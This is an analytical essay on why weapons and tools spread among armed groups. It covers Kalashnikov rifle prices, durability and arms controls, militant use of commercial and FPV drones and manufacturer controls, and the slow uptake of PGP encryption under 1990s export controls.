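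If switching rifles is hard, as path dependence implies, people should stay with the Kalashnikov even when a rival becomes plentiful, but in Somalia many apparently have not. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons in war zones, used a decade of data in *The rise of the G3 rifle on the illicit market in Somalia* and found a significant increase in G3s there, although the rifle takes a different and much more powerful cartridge. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime reports that the matching ammunition, some of it Saudi-made, is also increasingly common in northern Somalia. So buyers will take a different rifle when its cartridges are supplied too. Independent gunsmiths in Yemen had almost certainly modified many of these G3s before smugglers moved them, so some of the skilled work was done before the rifles reached Somali owners.

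### What prices can and cannot show

The most systematic evidence on supply is price data. Killicoat's *Weaponomics* (2007), a World Bank working paper, presents the first price index for the rifle across countries and years, and his chapter for the Small Arms Survey gives the full data. He collected 326 observations from 115 countries between 1986 and 2005, mostly from press reports and field research. Each is a price that a buyer outside government paid or was quoted. The average was $471 overall and $156 in Africa, and prices ranged from $12 in Angola in the early 1990s to $6,000 in Japan later that decade.

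Killicoat then used regression to see which features of a country went with high or low prices. Effective regulation, which he measured mainly with a World Bank index of bureaucratic competence, raised prices. Rifles also cost more the further a country was from Moscow, and less where neighbouring states spent a larger share of national income on their armed forces. He attributes the lower prices near such states to governments arming rebels across the border and to soldiers selling their weapons or losing them in raids. Rifles were also cheaper in countries with many past deaths from civil war, which he used as a rough indicator of how many guns were already around.

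His evidence on porous borders is indirect. Nobody had data on how porous borders were, so he used a variable for whether a country was in Africa, reasoning that African states have more neighbours on average and a reputation for weak border control. Rifles were much cheaper there, by about 200 dollars according to the chapter's text and 290 to 395 dollars according to its regression tables. Porous borders are a sensible guess at the reason, but the variable also picks up anything else that makes rifles cheap in Africa, such as past arms shipments that the other variables missed.

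The collapse of the Soviet Union had no statistically significant effect on Kalashnikov prices. From 1991 to 1995 they were slightly lower than the model would otherwise predict, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This casts some doubt on the popular account that military cutbacks flooded the market, which the London School of Economics paper quoted by The New Republic also favours. Killicoat thinks weapons had been changing hands throughout the Cold War, regardless of their original suppliers' politics, so 1991 changed less than people assume. He also concedes that only 45 of his observations come from before the collapse, which makes a change harder to detect.

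This supports the view that access governs price, though the models account for less than a fifth of the variation in prices. Every gun in the data is tolerant, so the value of tolerance cannot be estimated from these prices. In Iraq, prices changed greatly with no change in the rifle's design. Figures from Killicoat and Chivers put the price of a Kalashnikov there at 80 to 150 dollars before the 2003 invasion and 50 to 80 dollars after the army fell apart, when people seized and sold its stockpiles. By 2006 a basic model cost 400 to 800 dollars.

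Estimating what buyers pay for a rifle's tolerance of neglect would require comparing prices for different rifles sold in the same place. Blancafort, LeBrun and Varisco (2025) come closest in *Open Markets*. They worked with local researchers to record prices at informal arms markets in Afghanistan and Pakistan from late 2022 to mid-2024, after the Taliban had captured the old government's American and Soviet-pattern weapons. The American M4, a shorter version of the M16, was always the most expensive rifle. In most of Nangarhar province in mid-2024, the cheapest M4 cost $4,379 and the most expensive AK-pattern rifle cost $1,386. In late 2022, the M16 had sold for about the same price as an AK-pattern rifle in four of the five provinces surveyed.

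These figures are evidence against the strong claim, since buyers in a poor and dusty country pay three times as much for a rifle with a reputation for needing more care. The figures do not refute it, however. M4s are much scarcer than Kalashnikovs in Afghanistan, and the buyers may be rich commanders who want them for status. M4s may also be unusually easy to maintain there, because the Taliban captured so much American equipment along with the rifles.

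### Why old supply lasts

A defender of the strong claim can accept that politics and overproduction explain how the rifles arrived. The factories' customers have since changed sides, collapsed or stopped buying, but the rifles are still being fired. The defender can therefore argue that tolerance of poor upkeep may explain why they stayed in use after the supply ended.

Small differences in the yearly loss rate could greatly change how long a stock of rifles lasts. If a stock loses a fixed share *r* each year to breakage, loss and destruction, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *r*) raised to the power *t*, and the stock halves in ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − *r*) years. That is about 69 years for a stock that loses 1 per cent a year and about 14 years for one that loses 5 per cent. After sixty years, more than half of the first stock is left, compared with less than a twentieth of the second.

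| Years since manufacture | Share left, losing 1% a year | Share left, losing 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 40 | 67% | 13% |
| 60 | 55% | 5% |

If factories had made the 76 million Kalashnikovs at an even pace between 1949 and 2015, about 56 million would have survived to 2015 at the lower loss rate and about 22 million at the higher. The difference matters to policy because, at the lower rate, half of the present stock would still exist near the end of the century even if every factory closed tomorrow.

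Nobody knows the true attrition rate of Kalashnikovs. Killicoat assumed 5 per cent when discounting old wars in his model, which he considered consistent with a life of up to 50 years. Jenzen-Jones concluded that the available information is not enough to quantify attrition, but he lists many surviving rifles, including worn but working Kalashnikovs from the 1950s that coalition troops captured in Afghanistan. The parts that usually break, such as springs and wooden fittings, are easy to replace. The weak point is the gas tube, which is made of thin sheet metal and corrodes over a long time if the owner never cleans it.

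The best evidence on the age of these rifles comes from the central Sahel, where Conflict Armament Research examined more than 700 weapons that security forces in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger seized from jihadist groups between 2015 and 2023. Nearly 80 per cent were assault rifles. According to *The source of weapons held by radical Islamic organizations in the Sahel*, a summary from the Israeli counter-terrorism institute ICT, about 65 per cent of the weapons dated from the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and only 34 of 726 were made after 2011. If production had been steady and these groups had drawn evenly on the world's surviving Kalashnikovs, guns from those three decades would make up about 38 per cent of the total at an annual loss rate of 1 per cent, and 17 per cent at an annual loss rate of 5 per cent. The actual share is well above both, which durability alone cannot explain. It implies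 that the region received an unusual number of rifles during the Cold War and few since, and that enough of them lasted to equip fighters decades later.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2023) found that fighters from the 1990 Tuareg rebellions in Mali and Niger had kept many of their arms, and that AK-type rifles are often still effective in combat decades after manufacture. A group that can store rifles for that long and then use them again does not need a supplier in the meantime.

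The durability argument holds, but it also applies to many other rifles. Germany made only about 440,000 of the StG 44, the wartime assault rifle that inspired Soviet designers, yet fighters in Syria have used them in recent years. American M1 Garands from the 1940s are still on sale. Jenzen-Jones considers the Kalashnikov's reputation for reliability well deserved, but notes that many self-loading rifles keep working for decades, especially with decent storage and some care. Most steel rifles can outlast the political circumstances in which they were made. The Kalashnikov's extra tolerance probably matters most to owners who provide neither decent storage nor care, but estimating how much longer it makes their rifles last would require the missing loss rates.

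### What controls have achieved

The Soviet Union could not take back the design once it had given it away, and owners who can clean and repair their own rifles do not depend on the manufacturer. Controls therefore have to target the channels that rifles and cartridges still pass through: state stockpiles, borders, markets and the ammunition supply.

Destroying surplus weapons is the only measure that reduces the stock directly. Between 1991 and 2006, organised projects destroyed at least 8.5 million small arms, about three-quarters of them from state armed forces. That is roughly half a million weapons of all types a year, while factories worldwide were making something like a million AK-type rifles annually. The total destroyed was about 1 per cent of the 875 million firearms that the Small Arms Survey counted worldwide in 2007. Governments often prefer to sell their surplus, which leaves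 the number of weapons in the world unchanged. Since 1992, Croatia has sold or given away 63,884 of its old AK-type rifles and decommissioned or destroyed 5,899. Another 103,029 are in storage or reserve.

Marking and tracing weapons has done more to show where they come from than to limit their spread. Under the International Tracing Instrument, a United Nations agreement of 2005, states should put a unique mark on an essential part of each weapon, such as the receiver, which houses the moving parts. In *Point-Blank*, Conflict Armament Research used such marks to establish that at least a fifth of the Sahel weapons had come from the custody of eight North and West African states. It found no special supply line to the jihadists. Burkina Faso's president blames foreign powers for arming them, but these findings direct attention to the region's own armouries.

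Tracing is easy to defeat, however. Investigators frequently find weapons with their serial numbers ground off, according to Inkstick, and some governments and manufacturers do not cooperate. In southern Somalia, GI-TOC found more than 20 apparently Chinese rifles with false serial numbers that made them look Russian. Legitimate repairs can also confuse the record. When Britain upgraded its SA80 rifles in the early 2000s, it bought new receivers and gave them the old serial numbers. At a UN review meeting in June 2026, the chair, James Martin Larsen of Australia, said geopolitics and new technology were straining both the tracing agreement and the wider UN programme against illicit small arms, according to a UN transcript.

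Embargoes have a mixed record. Libya has been under a UN arms embargo since 2011, but a UNODC summary on ReliefWeb describes the country as a source, since 2019, of newly made AK-pattern rifles on the black market in northern Mali. Only 7 per cent of the weapons in the Sahel study came from the stocks of Libya's former ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, far less than is commonly assumed. The embargo probably does not explain that low share, since it concerned new transfers and these weapons were already in the country.

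National arms controls can fail even under a government that punishes people harshly. The Taliban introduced weapons permits, searched houses door to door and set a three-year prison sentence for smuggling and selling arms. Blancafort and colleagues found no apparent effect on availability in the informal markets they studied, partly because local commanders trade in weapons themselves. They describe cross-border trafficking as a slow drip rather than the flood many had feared. They also report that prices in Nangarhar and Kunar rose by 13 per cent for M4s and 38 per cent for M16s, but their own averages imply much larger rises. The average M4 price went from 1,787 to 3,813 dollars, a rise of 113 per cent, and the average M16 price from 1,020 to 2,434 dollars, a rise of 139 per cent. If the averages are right, American rifles became much scarcer or much more sought after, while Kalashnikov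 prices hardly moved.

Controlling trade routes physically seems to do more to limit supply. In late 2023 the Malian army and its Russian partners retook much of the rebel-held north, including Ber, a town where traffickers had stored and sold weapons openly. GI-TOC's *Arms trafficking routes into northern Mali have been disrupted* reports, from interviews with dealers, that an AK-47 in the city of Gao cost 200,000 to 300,000 CFA francs before the offensive and about 600,000 (920 euros) in February 2025. Demand also contributed to the increase. It had been growing since about 2022, and some people were apparently buying guns to qualify for a government scheme that takes former fighters into the army. Smugglers have also begun to open a new route from Nigeria. Killicoat estimated that a 10 per cent rise in the world price of rifles would lower the risk of civil war by only about 0.5 per cent,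 so even a doubling in one region may not reduce that risk very much.

Ammunition is the part of the rifle's upkeep that no owner can avoid. Near Mali's border with Mauritania, a cartridge now costs 1,250 to 1,500 CFA francs and a Kalashnikov 900,000 to a million, so about 700 rounds cost as much as the gun. Jenzen-Jones cites a design life of 10,000 to 15,000 rounds for Chinese Kalashnikov copies. At these prices, firing that many would cost at least a dozen times the price of the rifle. The ammunition is also much newer than the guns. Conflict Armament Research's *Stray Bullets* reports that a growing proportion of the cartridges recovered from jihadist groups in the Sahel had been made less than ten years before they were diverted, and that a significant share had most likely come from the stores of Sahelian states. A fighter there can inherit a rifle from the 1970s, but he needs a continuing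 supply of recent cartridges, which in many cases are lost or sold by the army he is fighting.

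## Why commercial drones spread

Small commercial drones have spread to armed groups on six continents, though they have almost none of the Kalashnikov's durability. A typical one is a light plastic aircraft with four exposed rotors and a battery that lasts about half an hour, and in a war it may survive only a few days. Drones spread because manufacturers automated most of the skilled work of flying and because prices fell so low that users could throw a broken one away.

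### How flying skill moved into the aircraft

A quadcopter, the usual four-rotor design, has no wings or tail to level it after a disturbance. If it tilts by 5 degrees and nothing corrects it, it accelerates sideways at about 0.86 metres per second squared, which is gravity times the tangent of the angle. After five seconds, ignoring air resistance, it is nearly 11 metres away and moving at about 15 kilometres an hour. A pilot flying one by hand has to notice each small tilt, counter it, and stop the correction before it overshoots.

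Consumer drones automated the work of piloting in stages. Motion sensors feed a small computer that adjusts the speed of each rotor hundreds of times a second to keep the aircraft level. With satellite positioning, the computer can also detect when the drone drifts and steer it back, so it hovers in place in a breeze when the pilot lets go of the controls. If the battery runs low or the radio link drops, the drone automatically returns to its take-off point and lands. The user mostly decides where to go and what to film.

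A commercial drone tolerates bad flying well but rain, sand and gunfire poorly. The manufacturer's engineers do the most skilled part of the upkeep, writing and updating the flight software.

In *Off the Shelf* (2020), political scientist Kerry Chávez and sociologist Ori Swed use a failed plot to illustrate how commercial drones have improved. In 2011 the FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, an American who had described to undercover agents a plan to fly explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol on remote-controlled aircraft. The aircraft needed a long runway, could carry little and were hard to keep stable. An aeronautics expert called the idea "kind of a joke, actually". Later commercial models take off vertically, stabilise themselves, avoid obstacles and carry far more. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the agents stopped Ferdaus before he could try.

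Libyan rebels fighting Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 got a small reconnaissance drone from a Canadian company. They needed "barely a day of training", according to someone with a stake in the company. Getting the drone to them was difficult, and it arrived only because a Canadian veteran carried it in a backpack to Malta and then took a tuna boat to the Libyan coast.

### Replacement instead of repair

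A group with a spare drone does not have to wait for repairs, and popular hobby models cost only a few hundred dollars when Chávez and Swed wrote. Leaving batteries aside, the average cost of a flight is the price of the drone times the chance of losing it, so an 800-dollar drone with a one-in-ten chance of loss costs 80 dollars a flight. The jihadist group Islamic State, which ran the largest such programme of its time, spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment (Rassler 2018, *The Islamic State and Drones*), a very small sum for an army.

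A low price also lets a group take risks. In an article for War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, Chávez and Swed point to Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran supplies with military drones. Hezbollah was the first such group to launch a drone, in 2004, and the first to arm one, in 2006, yet it accounted for only 3 per cent of the incidents in their data. They argue that weak groups hesitate to risk expensive aircraft against a powerful enemy. That is plausible, but Hezbollah's low share may also reflect its main enemy's air defences, which were among the best in the world, and a count of incidents gives more weight to groups that fly cheap drones every day.

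A group that constantly replaces its drones depends on its suppliers in a way that a group armed with rifles does not. In a steady state, the number of drones a group has equals weekly deliveries times the average number of weeks each drone lasts. A hypothetical group that receives 20 drones a week, each lasting two weeks on average, has about 40. If deliveries stop and losses continue at the same proportional rate, half the fleet is gone in ten days, and after eight weeks probably one drone is left or none. A stock of rifles that loses 5 per cent a year takes 14 years to halve.

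### Before and after 2013

Armed groups wanted drones long before they could use them well. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread nerve gas from a remote-controlled helicopter in 1994 and failed. Al-Qaeda considered a drone attack on the 2001 G8 summit in Italy but preferred a more familiar method. The Colombian army seized nine drones from the FARC guerrillas in 2002. Hezbollah and the Palestinian group Hamas made more progress with Iranian help.

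Chávez and Swed, in *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones*, put the turning point at around 2013. Until then, only higher-capacity groups had adopted drones. Rapid improvements in commercial models then made drones accessible to a broad range of militants, cartels and criminal syndicates. By 2020, Chávez and Swed's incident data covered 40 groups, only three of which had military-grade drones, all from Iran.

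They also found that the groups' successful drone operations rose along with the number of exhibitors at four commercial drone fairs between 2012 and 2018. This adds little evidence, because any two things that grew over those years would correlate whether or not one caused the other. The timing is more persuasive, because the groups' motives had not changed much, while commercial drones had become cheaper, easier to fly and more plentiful. Since those changes came at about the same time, the timing alone cannot separate the effect of ease of use from that of price or mass supply.

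Islamic State began flying drones in 2013, at first to scout and to film propaganda. In October 2016 a bomb hidden inside one of its drones killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. By January 2017 the group was dropping small munitions from modified quadcopters. At the peak that spring, during the battle for Mosul, it made between 60 and more than 100 such attacks a month in Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, who led US Special Operations Command, described a day with 70 drones in the air when his side's only response was "small arms fire". Military officials believed the attacks killed more than a dozen people. A surgeon in Mosul estimated his hospital was receiving at least ten people a day injured by them. In September 2017 there were only seven reported sightings of the group's drones.

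Rassler attributes Islamic State's success with drones to simple modifications, a supply network and central organisation. The group's buyers used at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Its fighters filled in four-page forms with checklists for before and after each flight, and it had its own workshops and pilot schools. It also controlled large areas and could take over factories there. Islamic State is therefore a poor example of a low-capacity actor, because although its drones were easy to fly, arming them and launching them by the dozen took an organisation that few groups could match.

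The lack of an international network may have delayed the Nigerian group Boko Haram's use of drones without preventing it. According to *Miniature Menace*, a study of the drone threat from armed groups, Boko Haram could have benefited greatly from drones but never built the network it needed to import them. Yet Chávez and Swed wrote in 2020 that the group had begun to use drones for surveillance.

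### Which groups took them up

The best statistical evidence on adoption is from *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption* (Chávez and Swed, 2024), which uses data on 998 armed groups active between 1995 and 2019 to estimate which characteristics were associated with having a drone programme. A group's network affiliations were the strongest predictor. Iranian sponsorship was also a predictor, and drug-trafficking groups and groups with more intense attack profiles were more likely to pursue drones.

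This supports networks as a rival explanation to ease of use, but it is weaker evidence against ease of use than it may seem. A comparison between groups can only detect the effects of things that differ between them. At any given time, the same consumer drone was on sale to every group and equally easy for each to fly. Ease of use could therefore explain the whole rise in adoption after 2013 and still not appear in the results, just as tolerance could not appear in a study of Kalashnikov prices. If consumer drones had made flying trivial, we would expect capacity to matter less and connections and motive to matter more, which is roughly what Chávez and Swed found.

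Two other problems limit what the result can show. A group that disbanded before 2013 could not have bought a good consumer drone, so its failure to adopt one is not evidence about its abilities or allies. Well-connected groups also tend to be larger and to attract more reporters and intelligence analysts, so their drones are more likely to be recorded. A stronger test would compare how much connections mattered before and after 2013. If allies mainly passed on flying skill, they should have mattered less once drones could fly themselves.

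More recent cases suggest that allies pass on more than flying skill. Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, calls knowledge transfer the most important outside influence on whether groups adopt drones. In late 2024 Islamic State's leadership sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its branch around Lake Chad. That branch then sent specialists to the Sahel branch, probably helping it attack the airport in Niamey, the capital of Niger, in January 2026. Al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch began dropping munitions from ordinary commercial quadcopters only in mid-2023, a decade after the supposed turning point. It got even these simple drones with help from the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen.

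If nearly anyone can fly a quadcopter after a day, the trainers are presumably teaching other skills, such as scouting a target and coordinating the drone with fighters on the ground. Much of that is tacit knowledge. Gartenstein-Ross, Jones and Shear, in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, likewise conclude that a group's ability to learn as an organisation drives its adoption of new technology. Ease of use seems to explain why so many groups could start using drones, and why they started when they did, much better than it explains which of them became dangerous.

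### Whether good enough beat best

Consumer drones are a weak test of the strong claim, because the leading models were both the easiest to use and the best of their kind. Islamic State preferred the Phantom, a popular hobby drone from the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker. The Phantom was on sale almost everywhere, and a buyer with a few hundred dollars did not have to give up performance for simplicity.

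The Phantom was far inferior to military aircraft, however. Chávez and Swed note that a commercial drone generally cannot stay over a target long enough to confirm who is there and wait until few bystanders are near. An army needs that ability to follow the laws of war, so the Phantom was good enough for groups that ignore them.

Captured aircraft are a rare case in which a group gets superior equipment it did not have to buy. In 2016 Islamic State seized 18 military-grade drones, including an American MQ-9 Reaper, two smaller American models and 13 Iraqi ones. It used most of them only to boast and make threats on social media. This looks like good evidence that a tool is of little use without its support crew, although some of the drones had probably crashed and could not be flown by anyone. A possible exception came in 2017, when insurgents reportedly flew a fairly advanced Iranian drone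 against American forces. Some sources think Islamic State had recovered it after a crash.

Hezbollah and Hamas are a better comparison because they had working military drones and still preferred commercial ones for some missions. In its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Hamas used small commercial drones to disable cameras and observation towers along the Gaza border, and also launched 35 attack drones of its own design. The two kinds of drone differed in both price and ease of use, so we cannot tell which explains the preference. The attack does show that a group with both kinds may use each for different jobs.

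### A drone that needs a pilot

The war in Ukraine made first-person-view (FPV) drones famous, and these demand much more of their users than camera drones do. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and steers the drone at high speed, usually into the target. The typical attack model has neither position hold nor automatic return, which make a camera drone easy to fly. It does not hover when the pilot lets go of the controls, and beginners typically practise for weeks, much of the time on simulators. Each drone usually makes one flight, so a unit needs a constant supply of new ones and people to assemble and adjust them.

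Ukraine could meet those needs. *On the Horizon*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes how its army worked with a growing network of small civilian workshops. By March 2024 the army was acquiring at least 50,000 FPV drones a month for a few hundred dollars each. In October President Zelensky put the country's production capacity at 4 million drones a year. One estimate put Ukraine's losses at 10,000 drones of all types a month.

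FPV drones cost no more than many camera drones, so price probably doesn't explain why only some groups have FPV drones. If the strong claim is right, low-capacity actors will stay with camera drones until somebody else does the difficult work. The record up to 2024 mostly fits this prediction. According to *On the Horizon*, most groups settled after 2018 into methods like those of Islamic State, and some lagged behind for lack of resources.

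The Syrian group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) went further, using FPV drones against tanks, artillery and command posts in the autumn 2024 offensive that brought down the government of Bashar al-Assad. By then HTS had governed territory in north-western Syria for years and had workshops in Idlib that used 3D printers. By Dass's account, its drone unit had been doing research and training operators for over ten years. Ukrainian intelligence also reportedly sent it about 150 FPV drones and about 20 experienced operators. The Houthis, the other group to move well beyond Islamic State's methods, did so mainly with long-range drones and Iranian support, and neither group was a low-capacity actor by the time it succeeded.

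The gap may be closing, however. Dass reports that several groups in the Sahel already use fibre-optic drones, which pilots control through a thin cable, so radio jamming does not stop them. That technique came out of the war in Ukraine only a few years ago. According to a UN report of July 2024, the Somali group al-Shabaab was recruiting engineers to develop its drones. Drug cartels have long used consumer drones to scout smuggling routes and carry contraband, and Mexican cartels have reportedly begun to fly FPV drones too. Much less is known about who builds those drones or trains the pilots.

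FPV drones may also become easier to fly, as camera drones did. *On the Horizon* describes commercial models that fly faster than 80 miles an hour and need little training, and predicts a new burst of terrorist drone use as a result. If that is right, the need for a trained pilot will have protected people from this weapon only temporarily. Attackers will still need a steady supply, because a drone that flies into its target has to be replaced after every attack.

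### Control by the manufacturer

Unlike a rifle maker, a drone maker can keep some control over its products after selling them. One way is geofencing, in which the drone's software stops it from flying in marked areas. In 2017 DJI added no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria. That May it also announced that owners who did not log in and activate their drones would lose live video and could fly no more than 50 metres away and 30 metres up.

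Islamic State's attacks did fall sharply that year, but the no-fly zones probably explain only a small part of the decline. Press reports described the zones in April, yet in late June a soldier near Raqqa, in Syria, told French journalists that drones struck his position 15 or 16 times a day. The group also built some of its own aircraft, and Rassler reports that it may have found ways around the restrictions. That summer, American aircraft destroyed its drone depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders responsible for the drones, and the group lost Mosul. Geofencing could also have hampered Iraqi forces, who had copied the group's tactics and were flying their own small drones.

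In January 2025 DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States. Its app now shows official airspace data and warns pilots who approach a restricted area, but it no longer blocks them. The company argued that responsibility should lie with the operator, as aviation rules provide. No American law required DJI to block flights, so the restrictions lasted only as long as the company chose to enforce them.

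Activation records have been more useful to investigators. Conflict Armament Research traced nine drones that Islamic State had used in Iraq and found that the group's suppliers had bought several of them in one country and activated them in another. One was bought from an Indian website in August 2016, activated in November, apparently in Britain, and found soon afterwards in Tal Afar, Iraq. These records can lead to a seller or middleman, but only after the drone has reached the war zone.

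Remote identification makes it possible to trace a drone during flight. Since 2024, American regulators have enforced a rule requiring most drones to broadcast their identity and position, along with the location of the pilot or the take-off point. The rule helps police find a careless hobbyist near an airport, but does little against someone planning a murder, who has no reason to obey it.

### Import bans and parts

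The strictest American controls concern where a drone was made. Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The FCC keeps a list of equipment that it considers a security risk and cannot authorise. In December 2025 it added all new models of foreign-made drones, and later exempted some drones and parts from countries other than China. *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the FCC planned to extend those exemptions until January 2028. Models approved before the ban stayed on sale, according to *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

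The FCC has since tried to close that gap. In July 2026 it proposed to stop imports and sales of approved products from nine companies (sUAS News, *Rupprecht Law*, 2026). *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands* (Moon, 2026) describes a move against firms suspected of selling DJI drones under their own names. The FCC also proposed to ban foreign drones with features it regards as military-grade, such as swarming and infrared cameras. This ban would cover models already on the market, and public comments are open until 2 September (Popa, *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*, 2026). None of these proposals would stop people from flying drones they already own.

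DJI sued over the import ban in February 2026. It is also challenging its inclusion on a separate Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support China's military. Being on the list bars the Defense Department from contracting with DJI. In August, an appeals court ordered a lower court to reconsider the Pentagon list case because the judge had relied only on the unclassified record (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*).

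These measures mostly address American dependence on Chinese technology and the risk of spying, so it would be unfair to judge them by how well they disarm militants. They would not be very effective at that, because a United States import ban does not affect sales in other countries. Seven of the nine drones that investigators traced from Iraq came from distributors in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait, or from websites run from those countries.

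Controls on parts would address the problem more directly, because a group that loses drones every week has to keep buying. Two Bangladeshi brothers helped run the Islamic State supply network that Rassler describes, using companies in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. In March 2015 one of them placed 12 orders for drone parts with the same company in a single day, worth more than $16,000, for delivery to Sanliurfa, a Turkish town an hour's drive from a border crossing that Islamic State held. The sales appear to have been legal. A different company cancelled one of his orders, for counter-surveillance equipment, only because the delivery address did not match the one on his payment account. Turkish authorities held up another shipment, of rocket flight computers, and returned it to the seller.

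Ordinary checks by sellers and customs officers can cause some trouble for low-capacity buyers, but they work less well against FPV drones. The motors, cameras and circuit boards in those drones are also used in hobby aircraft, and workshops can print some of the other parts. A group that assembles its own drones avoids whatever control a company such as DJI has over a finished one, but it has to do the upkeep itself.

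### Defending against drones in the air

Once a drone is flying, defenders can only jam it, capture it or shoot it down. In 2017 the Pentagon launched a $700 million crash programme to develop ways of doing so. But defences protect only the places where they are installed, so an attacker can choose another place. They can also be very expensive. Israel once fired a Patriot missile, which costs millions of dollars, at a drone that had strayed from the war in Syria. Chávez and Swed recommend defences whose cost is in proportion to the drones they stop, and expect soldiers on the ground to do most of the defending.

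Attacks on the people and workshops behind Islamic State's drones probably did more to end its drone campaign than any device that stopped drones in flight. American officials believed these attacks had worked, at least in the short term, but they could not stop others from copying the idea. In October 2017, a month after reported sightings of Islamic State's drones had fallen to seven, Mexican authorities arrested four men in Guanajuato who had an AK-47 and a commercial drone rigged to drop a bomb.

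## Why strong encryption spread

Strong encryption has been free since June 1991, when the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Anyone with a computer could copy it, it could cross borders without being smuggled, and it never wore out. Graham (2016), in *How Terrorists Use Encryption*, an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, sees no difference between PGP's encryption and the "military grade" kind. Yet few people took it up over the next 25 years, and then in 2016 more than a billion people got strong encryption almost at once. The increase came from a change in who did the upkeep, since neither price nor quality had changed enough to explain it.

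### Keys and who looks after them

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret value, can unscramble it. Older chat apps encrypted messages only as far as the company's server, which stored them in readable form, and police could get them with a court order. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles the message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company cannot read the messages it passes on, but it still has records of who wrote to whom and when, called metadata.

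The two devices need a shared key, and for most of history people had to hand it over in advance. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to agree on one in public. In a small example, Ana and Ben openly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. Ana picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends Ben the remainder, 8. Ben picks 15, does the same and sends back 19. Ana then raises 19 to the power 6, Ben raises 8 to the power 15, and each divides by 23. Both get a remainder of 2, which is their key. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19 but neither secret. With numbers hundreds of digits long, no ordinary computer can work out the secrets in a useful time. The number each person sends is a public key, and the one each keeps is a private key.

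This arithmetic doesn't prove that the 19 came from Ben. An impostor who sends Ana his own number in place of Ben's, and does the same to Ben, shares a key with each of them and can read their messages while passing them along. So somebody has to check that each public key belongs to the right person, as well as make the keys, publish the public ones, fetch other people's, back up the private ones, cancel any that are lost or stolen, and keep the software up to date. With PGP, the user did all of this.

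PGP also had low tolerance for mistakes. A user who lost a private key permanently lost access to anything encrypted for it. Other mistakes can go unnoticed. A soldier knows when a rifle has jammed, but a message accidentally sent unencrypted still arrives, so the sender may never find out.

### Twelve people and ninety minutes

*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) reports the best-known test of whether ordinary people could use PGP. Whitten and Tygar chose PGP 5.0 because its interface, with labelled buttons and icons, was good by the standards of ordinary software. The twelve participants were experienced email users aged 20 to 49 with at least some college education, but none could explain the difference between public and private keys. Each played a campaign volunteer who had to email a candidate's secret itinerary to five colleagues, encrypted and digitally signed to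 prove who sent it. Participants had 90 minutes and the manuals, and the experimenters posed as the colleagues and answered their emails.

Four of the twelve succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of those three seems to have assumed that the software encrypted everything automatically, as WhatsApp would 17 years later. Seven encrypted the message with their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read it, and only two of the seven fixed the mistake in time. Another made new sets of keys for all five colleagues.

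The result probably makes PGP look easier to use than it was, because two of the four successes came only after fairly explicit hints from the experimenters. The test also covered very little long-term upkeep. A careful user of PGP 5.0 prepared for losing a key by backing up all the keys, cancelling that key, backing up again and then restoring the first backup. The experimenters prompted three of the successful participants to make the certificate this procedure produces, and none managed it.

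Twelve people is a small sample, though, and four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 14 to 61 per cent. A determined militant can also spend weeks learning a program. But people also struggled with Mailvelope, a newer PGP tool that works inside webmail. BuzzFeed News reported that in a 2015 study, nine pairs of participants failed to exchange an encrypted message, and only one of the nine got as far as swapping public keys.

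Low usage figures are consistent with these tests. The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike counted fewer than four million public keys ever published for PGP-type software, and only about 50,000 in its core network of users who had vouched for one another (Marlinspike 2015, *GPG And Me*). His count misses people who sent their keys privately, as three of Whitten and Tygar's participants did, but even several times four million would be a tiny share of email users. The instructions for GPG, a free PGP-type program, ran to more than 16,000 words.

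Some low-capacity groups did manage to use PGP. Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, credits it with protecting witnesses to war crimes in Guatemala and helping to evacuate 8,000 civilians during the Kosovo conflict. These users had an unusually strong reason to learn it, and someone may have taught them.

### The export controls of the 1990s

Governments still worried that PGP would spread. The United States classed encryption software as a munition, and in 1994 it generally refused export licences for products with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. A computer testing a billion keys a second would try every 40-bit key in 18 minutes, every 56-bit key in a little over two years, and every 128-bit key in about 10²² years.

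The export rules were hard to apply to code that people could copy or print. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how the engineer Phil Karn asked in 1994 whether he could send a cryptography textbook abroad. The State Department let him export the book but not a floppy disk containing the same code. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years because PGP had reached foreign users, then dropped the case in early 1996. Zimmermann thinks the investigation made PGP more popular. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries. On average, these products were comparable in quality to American ones.

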